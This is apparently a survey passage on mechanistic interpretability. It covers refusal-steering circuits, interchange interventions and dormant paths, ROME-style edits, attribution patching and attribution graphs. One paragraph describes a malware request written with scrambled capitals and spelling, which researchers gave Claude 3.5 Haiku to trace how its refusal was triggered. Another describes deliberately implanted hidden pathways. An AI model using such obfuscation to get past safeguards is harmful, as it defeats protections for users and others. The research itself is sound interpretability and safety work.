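Cheng and colleagues studied which components respond to a refusal-steering vector after it enters the residual stream. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on the same text with and without the vector, so every difference between a model's two runs came from the vector. They then used a gradient approximation to score the connections between components.

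Keeping about 10% of the connections at their steered values, and giving all the others their unsteered values, preserved 85% of the vector's effect on the logit difference. The connections outside this 10% circuit had almost no effect on their own. Though small, the circuit contains about 900 connections in the 2-billion-parameter model and 16,100 in the 8-billion-parameter one, so steering along a single direction changed the output through many connections.

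The researchers next blocked different kinds of response while the model wrote its answers. The losses are averages over the three models.

| What they blocked | Average loss of steering's effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 8.83% |
| All changes in the values that heads copy | 64% |
| The vector's direct contribution to those values | 47% |
| The vector's direct input to the MLPs | 45% |

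The vector works mostly by changing what heads copy and what MLPs compute, and hardly at all by changing where heads attend. The losses add up to more than 100% because they overlap. For example, an MLP may respond to the vector by writing something that a later head copies, and blocking either step stops the effect that passes through both.

Part of the reason may be that the researchers add the same vector $s$ at every token position. A head's attention weights $A_{ij}$ at position $i$ sum to 1, so, leaving normalisation aside,

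$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}(z_j + s) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,z_j + W_{OV}\,s.$$

The head adds $W_{OV}\,s$ to its output wherever it attends. If we also ignore position encodings, adding $s$ everywhere shifts every key by the same amount. This changes all the scores for a given query equally, and the softmax cancels the change, so only a change in the query can redirect the head's attention. The argument is exact only for the first layer that reads the vector, because later layers also receive earlier layers' responses to it, which differ between positions.

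The result may not extend to other behaviours, since Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal. In the indirect object task, for example, the S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers' queries, so freezing attention patterns would block most of their effect. Cheng and colleagues also did not examine in detail what the MLPs do with the vector.

They did test other vectors for the same behaviour. Two trained by gradient descent had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other and with the difference-of-averages vector. But the circuits for all three overlapped by about 90% or more, and each vector kept most of its effect when restricted to another's circuit. Several different directions can therefore act through the same components, which makes it hard to call any one of them *the* direction for the behaviour.

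### Steering at different depths

If the model has one direction for a behaviour, a vector that works at an early layer might turn into the vector that works at a later one. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested this with vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at one layer, repeating this for each layer and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Vectors at many different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar improvements.

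A vector added at an early layer changed the later layers in a different direction from the vectors trained there. One layer after the researchers added it, the change in the residual stream still pointed in nearly the same direction on every token, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8 in the Qwen model. Over more layers, the change varied more from token to token and was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers. By the final layer, vectors from all the earlier layers had produced similar changes (cosine similarities of at least 0.75), but the vector trained at the final layer had a similarity of only about 0.21 with those changes.

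In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector mostly raised the probability that the answer would begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the equivalent word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

The vector for the second-to-last layer passes through only one more layer, so Sinii and colleagues could test its routes separately. In the Qwen model, adding it after the final layer's attention, where it could affect only the MLP and the output, kept more than half of the gain. Also adding it to the value input of one head recovered the rest, but adding it to single query or key inputs had little effect. As in the equation above, the head adds the same vector whatever it attends to. A vector they trained at the point just after attention worked equally well, so that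 head isn't essential, and the routes through the MLP and directly to the output are enough.

These results complicate single-direction explanations because a score alone does not distinguish a vector that changes the opening word from one that changes what an MLP computes. Both can improve the score by similar amounts.

### A swap that opens a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping can produce the right output by a path the model does not normally use. This can happen even though the new projection comes from a real prompt, which makes swapping seem safer than steering.

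Their example is a tiny network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The network copies its input $x$ to the output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also contains $x$, but it has no connection to the output, so it is causally disconnected. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

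Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out $h_3$ completely, and swap its value from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The projections are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds

$$\frac{5-1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (2,\,2,\,0).$$

| Unit | Weight to output | Run with $x=1$ | Run with $x=5$ | $x=1$ after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
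| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, just as it would if the input had been replaced. But $h_3$, the only unit that normally carries the input, still holds its old value. The swap works because $h_1$ differs between the runs, and swapping along the direction turns this difference into a change in $h_2$, which raises the output by 4.

The same thing can happen in an MLP. Let $h$ and $h'$ be its hidden activations on two prompts, and $W$ the matrix that maps them to the stream. Suppose $v = (v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt{2}$, where the two parts are perpendicular and have length 1. The disconnected part distinguishes the prompts, but $W v_{\text{disc}} = 0$. The dormant part can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. Swapping along $v$ then changes what the MLP writes by

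$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v_{\text{disc}}\cdot(h'-h)\big)\,W v_{\text{dorm}}.$$

Swapping along either part alone would change nothing. The combination takes its signal from one part and its effect from the other.

MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden space is disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that any MLP between two components that communicate through the stream is likely to contain such a direction, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. The hidden neurons respond to whatever is in the stream, so some disconnected direction will usually distinguish the prompts. Another direction will usually write towards what the later component reads.

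### The test on the indirect object task

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov's team used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then swapped the values along each direction between test prompts that listed the two names in opposite orders. The test prompts used new names and sentence templates.

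The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers that became the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
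| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while swapping the entire MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer. If the MLP normally passed on the names' positions, swapping all of it should also have changed the answer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. DAS also found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

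Another possible reading is that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position and normally cancel out, so swapping one would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely that nearly every MLP along such a route would contain a pair that cancels so exactly.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Its effect persisted when the researchers removed the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries, and the S-inhibition heads write along it. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names. The researchers recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, since a signal can easily bypass a single MLP.

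MLP 8 comes before the name mover heads, and swapping a single direction inside it changes what they do. Both facts would be true even if MLP 8 contributed nothing to the task in the intact model, so they don't show that it normally affects the task through those heads.

### The link to editing facts

A similar effect could explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, tracing a fact does not predict where an edit will work. ROME, the main editing method in their tests, makes a rank-one change to one MLP's output matrix:

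$$W' = W + a\,b^\top.$$

For hidden activations $h$, this adds $(b\cdot h)\,a$ to what the MLP writes. Compare this with subtracting a multiple of a direction, $h \to h - (v\cdot h)\,v$, where $v$ may have any length. What the MLP writes then changes by

$$-(v\cdot h)\,Wv.$$

This is exactly a rank-one edit with $a = Wv$ and $b = -v$. To imitate a given ROME edit, Makelov and colleagues look for a $v$ whose output $Wv$ points along $a$. Adding a disconnected vector to $v$ doesn't change $Wv$, so they choose one that makes $v\cdot h$ match the edit's response to different activations as closely as possible.

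In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting interventions behaved much like the ROME edits. Without the disconnected part of $v$, they raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. So an edit can succeed by activating a dormant path, even in a layer that never stored the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues' edits succeeded in very late layers of GPT-J.

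The evidence does not show that every ROME edit works this way, and the comparison did not test whether related facts changed consistently.

Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that replaced one fact with another, for example making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These swaps often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP activation.

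### The reply

DAS's developers rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, call these effects facts about how networks represent information. (The reply's first author, Zhengxuan Wu, is not the Zekun Wu who led the tool-choice study.)

They first return to the toy network, where $h_3$ is supposed to be the genuine direction. It also has a disconnected part:

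$$(0,0,1) = (0,\,-0.4,\,0.8) + (0,\,0.4,\,0.2).$$

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output, since $2\times(-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. If we remove it and swap along what remains, using the same runs as before, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction therefore loses 80% of its effect and fails the test. By the same calculation, the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ loses only 60%.

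This objection depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues swap the whole projection onto it, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. A direct calculation then gives an output of 5 for both directions, so both pass, although according to the reply, rescaling should make the problem worse. Both pass because the toy network has only one output, and after rescaling, the remainder is always the one direction that determines that output. The test therefore cannot separate the genuine direction from the illusory one here, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that real models are different because heads and MLPs are meaningful units.

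The reply's criticism of the experiments is more persuasive. In the indirect object task, the direction in MLP 8 changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. A large fall in the logit difference may not change any answers. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by pointing out that several components usually share a task, so a component that reliably removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

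The factual-recall test has a clearer weakness, because the researchers trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer, and it probably would not work for other facts.

Their own experiments on the indirect object task agree with the original ones about location. A trained direction changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases in the stream after layer 8, but in only about 4% in the MLP. Even for this well-supported direction, several heads write the position. No single head in layer 8 was enough on its own, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%.

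The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Both groups find the position information in the residual stream and almost none of it in MLP 8. Whatever we call the effect, a successful swap inside an MLP is not enough to show that the MLP takes part in the behaviour.

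### Activations the model would not produce

After the swap in the toy network, $h_2$ is 2, a value no input could produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create such unnatural states. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, even though both coordinates came from natural activations. The paper also reports unnatural activations in real models after adding differences of averages, after DAS and after reconstruction by sparse autoencoders.

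An unnatural activation can be harmless if it differs only in ways that don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call one pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, and they cite the dormant path as an example. Which label applies depends on the claim, because the signal's path matters for explaining the original behaviour but may not matter for controlling the output.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. This result is weak by itself, because a limited context window allows only finitely many prompts, and nearly any small change to an activation would give one that none of them produces. The size of the change is more informative. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often needs a norm at least as large as that of the activation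 itself.

If a model's natural activations lie along a curve, steering them in a straight line moves them off it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) both compared straight steering with steering along the curve. Steering along the curve kept the model's predictions closer to natural ones.

Shih and colleagues measured how far effective steering can be from what the model does naturally. They tested a Qwen model on changing verbs to the past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples of the task, with the inputs and outputs either correctly paired or shuffled so that they no longer matched. They built each steering vector from the average outputs of attention heads that help with the task, and added it to the shuffled prompts. For comparison,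 they copied the last token's natural activations from the correct prompt, either at one layer or at that layer and every later one.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations at all remaining layers | 100% (reference) | 100% (reference) |
| Natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at full size | 54% | 82% |
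| Steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change at that layer, so steering did not work by restoring the activation that the correct prompt produces there. The model may still have a natural representation of the task at other tokens or in later layers. The reference is also generous, because copying the last token's activation at the final layer directly reproduces the correct prompt's output.

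In Llama, none of the other vectors tested at the same length had nearly as large an effect as the task's own vector. In Qwen, three of them had effects of 61 to 67%, larger than that of the task's own vector, and one of the three was the vector for a different task. Comparing the task's vector only with random vectors would not have revealed this, because a random vector had an effect of just 18%.

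Discarding interventions that move activations too far from their natural values doesn't work well, as Liu and Chen (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they left the models' normal behaviour unchanged, but an intervention could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

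Each detection method's score is how often it ranked a successful intervention that used a hidden pathway above one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance. Interventions that worked through a hidden pathway were often closer to natural activations than successful ones that didn't.

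Checking the later layers was more useful. Liu and Chen forced each later MLP neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their natural range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, it was much less reliable, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. The check could therefore miss a dormant path spread over many neurons.

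Training a direction with DAS makes the problem worse, because DAS favours any direction that produces the right output. When a detectable hidden pathway was present, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on that pathway.

These pathways were artificial, so the figures do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a subject-verb agreement task depended on such neurons when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. A method may rely on dormant paths more often when it cannot use the model's normal route.

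## Scoring many paths at once with gradients and replacement models

Exact path patching tests one connection or path at a time, which is far too slow for a model with $10^{17}$ paths, so researchers also estimate many effects at once. Some methods use gradients, some replace the MLPs with easier-to-trace substitutes, and others divide up the computation of a single run.

### Attribution patching

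Let $h$ be what a component writes on the clean prompt, $h'$ what it writes on the corrupted prompt, and $Y$ the measure of behaviour. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of $Y$:

$$\text{NIE}\approx(h-h')\cdot\nabla_h Y\big|_{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{PIE}\approx(h-h')\cdot\nabla_h Y\big|_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

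The first estimate approximates noising, and the second approximates denoising. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. Nanda calculates that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about 30,000 times less computation this way than by patching. The saving is larger for neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

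Unlike direct logit attribution, this method includes indirect effects, because the gradient passes through all the later layers. In the first worked example, an early MLP wrote 2, and each unit it wrote added 0.5 to the logit directly and 1.5 through a late head. The gradient is $0.5+1.5=2$, so the estimate is $2\times2=4$, which is exactly the MLP's total effect.

The estimate is exact there because the example is linear. In the nonlinear example, the head writes $h=2$ and the MLP outputs $2\times\text{ReLU}(h-1)=2$, so together they give a logit of 4. Removing the head lowers the logit by 4. But the gradient is 3 at $h=2$ and 1 at $h=0$, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 6 with the clean run's gradient and 2 with the corrupted run's.

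Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They were accurate for head outputs and most layer outputs but inaccurate for the residual stream and the first MLP. A linear estimate works best for changes that are small relative to the rest of the stream, and the first MLP's output is large at that depth. Later layers also seem to use it as an extended token embedding. The method is therefore least reliable for the MLP whose removal reversed the model's preference on this task.

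### From components to connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$. If $a_u$ is what $u$ writes and $i_v$ is the input of $v$, the score is

$$\text{EAP}(u\to v)=(a_u-a_u')\cdot\nabla_{i_v}Y\big|_{\text{clean}}.$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient at every input, so the compute needed hardly grows with the number of connections. ACDC, the 2023 automated search described earlier, patches each connection it tests. Connections it has already dropped stay at their corrupted values, so each later decision depends on the earlier ones. EAP instead scores each connection as if nothing else had changed.

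*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains a further weakness of EAP, called saturation. If the output barely responds to small changes around the clean prompt, the gradient there is close to zero, even if the full patch would have a large effect. EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient over $m$ steps between the two prompts:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u\to v)=(a_u-a_u')\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{i_v}Y\Big|_{x'+\frac km(x-x')},$$

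where $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts' input embeddings. In the example with one head and one MLP, the average gradient between $h=0$ and $h=2$ is 2, which gives the correct effect of 4. In a real model, changing the embeddings changes every component at once, so the average does not guarantee the right answer for each connection.

As in the four-pass version of path patching, both scores cover all the paths that share a connection, not one complete path.

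### What a first-order score leaves out

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. If a head puts nearly all its attention weight on one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect, but replacing the query entirely may shift its attention to another token. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

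The other reason is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $10-9.9=0.1$, a tenth of the true effect. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute scores. Blocking the gradient disrupts the cancellation. Of the three worst cases GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, and the third had no direct effect.

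Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe the error more generally. Let $\delta$ be the change in one component's output. Then the change in $Y$ is

$$\Delta Y=\nabla Y\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\dots,$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $Y$ with respect to that output. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second depends on how the whole network downstream bends, and Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own. The two had almost no correlation, and using a neuron's own curvature as a correction made the estimates worse.

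Calculating the second term takes only one extra backward pass. Dividing the change into several steps makes the correction more accurate. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | First-order | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
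| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the indirect object task, except in Pythia-410M, where a single step overshoots. It barely helps with factual recall, the behaviour with the best evidence for MLPs that act through later attention. The corrupted prompts for that task may be part of the reason, because Zhang and Wang made them by replacing one token with a random one.

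For example, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th among all heads, while patching ranked it 7th. This head is one of the previous-token heads in the indirect object circuit, so it affects the answer only through later heads. The correction raised it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang correct each component's score separately, so the scores still leave out interactions between components. JuntaLearner addresses these interactions by patching sets of components at the same time.

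### Benchmark results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark for comparing such methods. It covers the indirect object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, giving the rest their values from another prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, a circuit $\mathcal C$ in a model $\mathcal N$ has the faithfulness

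$$f(\mathcal C)=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. The benchmark reports the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, which rewards finding whatever supports the right answer. It also reports the area between this curve and 1, which rewards matching the full model, including the parts that work against the answer. The first score can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out opposing components can outperform the full model.

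Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that train a mask over the components located circuits best. A later paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), reports that RelP, which uses modified rules for passing gradients through nonlinear parts, works well in place of integrated gradients on Llama 3.1. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), also later work, improves how to choose connections using EAP-IG scores. The signs of these scores are supposed to show whether a connection helps or hurts, but they can be unstable.

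A method can find a good circuit without accurately scoring single components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, which replaces ordinary gradients with ones meant to account for interactions, and tested it on MIB. Zhang and Wang found that, on 12 of 13 tasks, GIM's scores matched the patching effects of single components less closely than those of plain attribution patching. They note that GIM has a different goal, which is to find circuits that preserve the behaviour.

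MIB's main circuits treat each MLP as a single block, so they can show that an MLP matters but not which part of it does. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the benchmark to individual MLP neurons and to features from sparse autoencoders. It trains the attribution scores instead of deriving them from gradients alone.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, open up the MLPs by replacing them. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose units (features) imitate the MLPs while only a few are active at a time. With $x^\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat y^\ell$ of that layer's MLP output are

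$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the MLPs, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

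To study one prompt, they make two further changes. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at the values from the original run, and they add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. With everything nonlinear either replaced or fixed, the effect of one feature on another's input is linear, and the connection between features $s$ and $t$ has the weight

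$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all linear routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through the values that attention heads copy. A connection can therefore pass through several heads but not through another feature. These features, connections and error nodes make up an attribution graph, which ends at the logit of the predicted token.

To measure indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues replace the weights with their absolute values and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ contains the influence along paths with two connections, $A^3$ along paths with three, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

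$$I+A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Subtracting $I$, which only records each node's influence on itself, leaves the indirect influence matrix $B$. No path forms a cycle, so the sum is finite.

Suppose the early MLP and late head from the first worked example were features. The early feature directly contributes 1 to the logit and the late feature contributes 3, so their scaled weights are ¼ and ¾. The late feature gets all its input from the early one, so that connection has weight 1. The late feature's influence on the logit is ¾. The early feature's influence is $\frac14+\frac34\times1=1$, because it includes the path through the late feature, whereas direct attribution counts only the ¼.

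Because influence is computed from absolute values, it measures how much signal passes through a node rather than the node's net effect. If the early feature added 2 directly and subtracted 2 through the late one, its influence would still be 1, although removing it would change nothing.

### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues checked influence against experiments on the original model. Influence predicted how much removing a feature changed the output better than the feature's direct connection to the logit did, so the multi-step paths carry information. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the earlier feature changed the later one.

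One layer after an intervention, the change in the replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the change in the original model, and the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. A graph is therefore least reliable for the long indirect paths that other methods also tend to miss.

The cross-layer transcoder also shortens paths. On average, a path from input to output had 2.3 connections, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. On one prompt, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven features for "Copenhagen", each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but the graph shows the wrong path if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

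Error nodes hide part of the computation as well. Nothing leads into them, so a trace stops when it reaches one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that error nodes make the replacement model match the original exactly on a single prompt. In one representative graph, features accounted for 61% of the influence from input to output, and error nodes for the rest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal features got their input.

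### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph includes what a head copies but not why it attends to that token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which fixing the patterns makes the direct effects exact but leaves out any effect on the patterns themselves.

For some behaviours, this removes the part that needs explaining. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an induction head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Such a graph would also miss how the S-inhibition heads redirect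 the name movers.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already described a way to include attention. The query and the key are each a sum over features, so the attention score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. Ge and colleagues first trace the values through the graph, then pick the important attention scores and trace those back to pairs of features.

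They applied this to GPT-2 small on a text that repeats "WebM", where the model has to predict "M" after the second "Web". A feature in the first MLP that represents "M" supplied 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts "M", mostly through attention head 5.1. The head attended to the earlier "M" because features for "Web", including some from the first two MLPs, matched features that mark a token as preceded by "Web". Early MLPs therefore contributed to both what the head copied and where it attended.

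The difficulty is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the problem by training a model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. In GPT-2 trained this way, accounting for 90% of the attribution for a connection took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. This makes the routes through attention much easier to list, but the extra training changes the model, so they may not be the routes the original used.

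### Graphs that end at a direction

An attribution graph can end at a direction instead of a logit. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, uses a direction to detect a concept such as toxicity. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to find what produces this direction in the model's activations. For each prompt, they built one graph ending at the probe's direction and another ending at the next token. They then removed either the features found in only one graph or those found in both.

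| Features removed from Gemma-2-2B | Change in toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | −61.2 | 0% |
| Only in the token's graph | −0.7 | 100% |
| In both graphs | −66.0 | 38% |

The first row shows that the reading along a direction can fall by more than half without changing the next token, although the direction may still affect later tokens. The separation is also partly due to how Palit and colleagues chose the features, because the first two groups exclude features that appear in both graphs. The third group lowered the toxicity score more than the first and changed some tokens.

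The result was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-specific features lowered the truthfulness score by only 12.0 from 41.9 and changed 25% of tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the score, so in that case the graph did not show what the direction depended on.

### Complete Path Contribution

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score whole paths, keeping the signs. Let $\alpha$ move the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (such as zero) at $\alpha=0$ to the real input $x$ at $\alpha=1$. A path $p$ passes through one unit in each layer, with activations $A_0,A_1,\dots,A_L$. Its contribution is

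$$C_p=\int_0^1\frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{\partial A_0}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The product measures how much a small change at the input affects the output through this path alone, and the integral adds up these effects from the baseline to the input.

The contributions add up exactly for a simple reason. The total change in the output is the integral of its rate of change with respect to $\alpha$. By the chain rule, that rate is the sum of such products over all paths. Integrating each product separately therefore gives

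$$\sum_p C_p=y(x)-y(x').$$

Summing the scores of all paths through a neuron gives the neuron's contribution, and summing the scores of all paths from an input gives that input's integrated gradient. The path formula comes from work in 2020. Liu and colleagues added a way to treat paths, neurons and larger parts consistently, and a faster search.

Their toy network has inputs $a$ and $b$ and computes $d=a+b-ab$. A middle unit $c=ab$ inhibits $d$, so there are four paths, two of them direct and two through $c$. Take $a=-1$ and $b=2$, which gives $d=3$, with zero as the baseline:

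| Path | Path Contribution | Loss if only this path is corrupted | Gain if only this path is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a\to d$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $a\to c\to d$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $b\to c\to d$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $b\to d$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The direct path from $a$ contributes −1 and the indirect path contributes 1, so the total contribution of $a$ is 0. A ranking of components by total contribution would leave out $a$, even though it affects the output through both paths.

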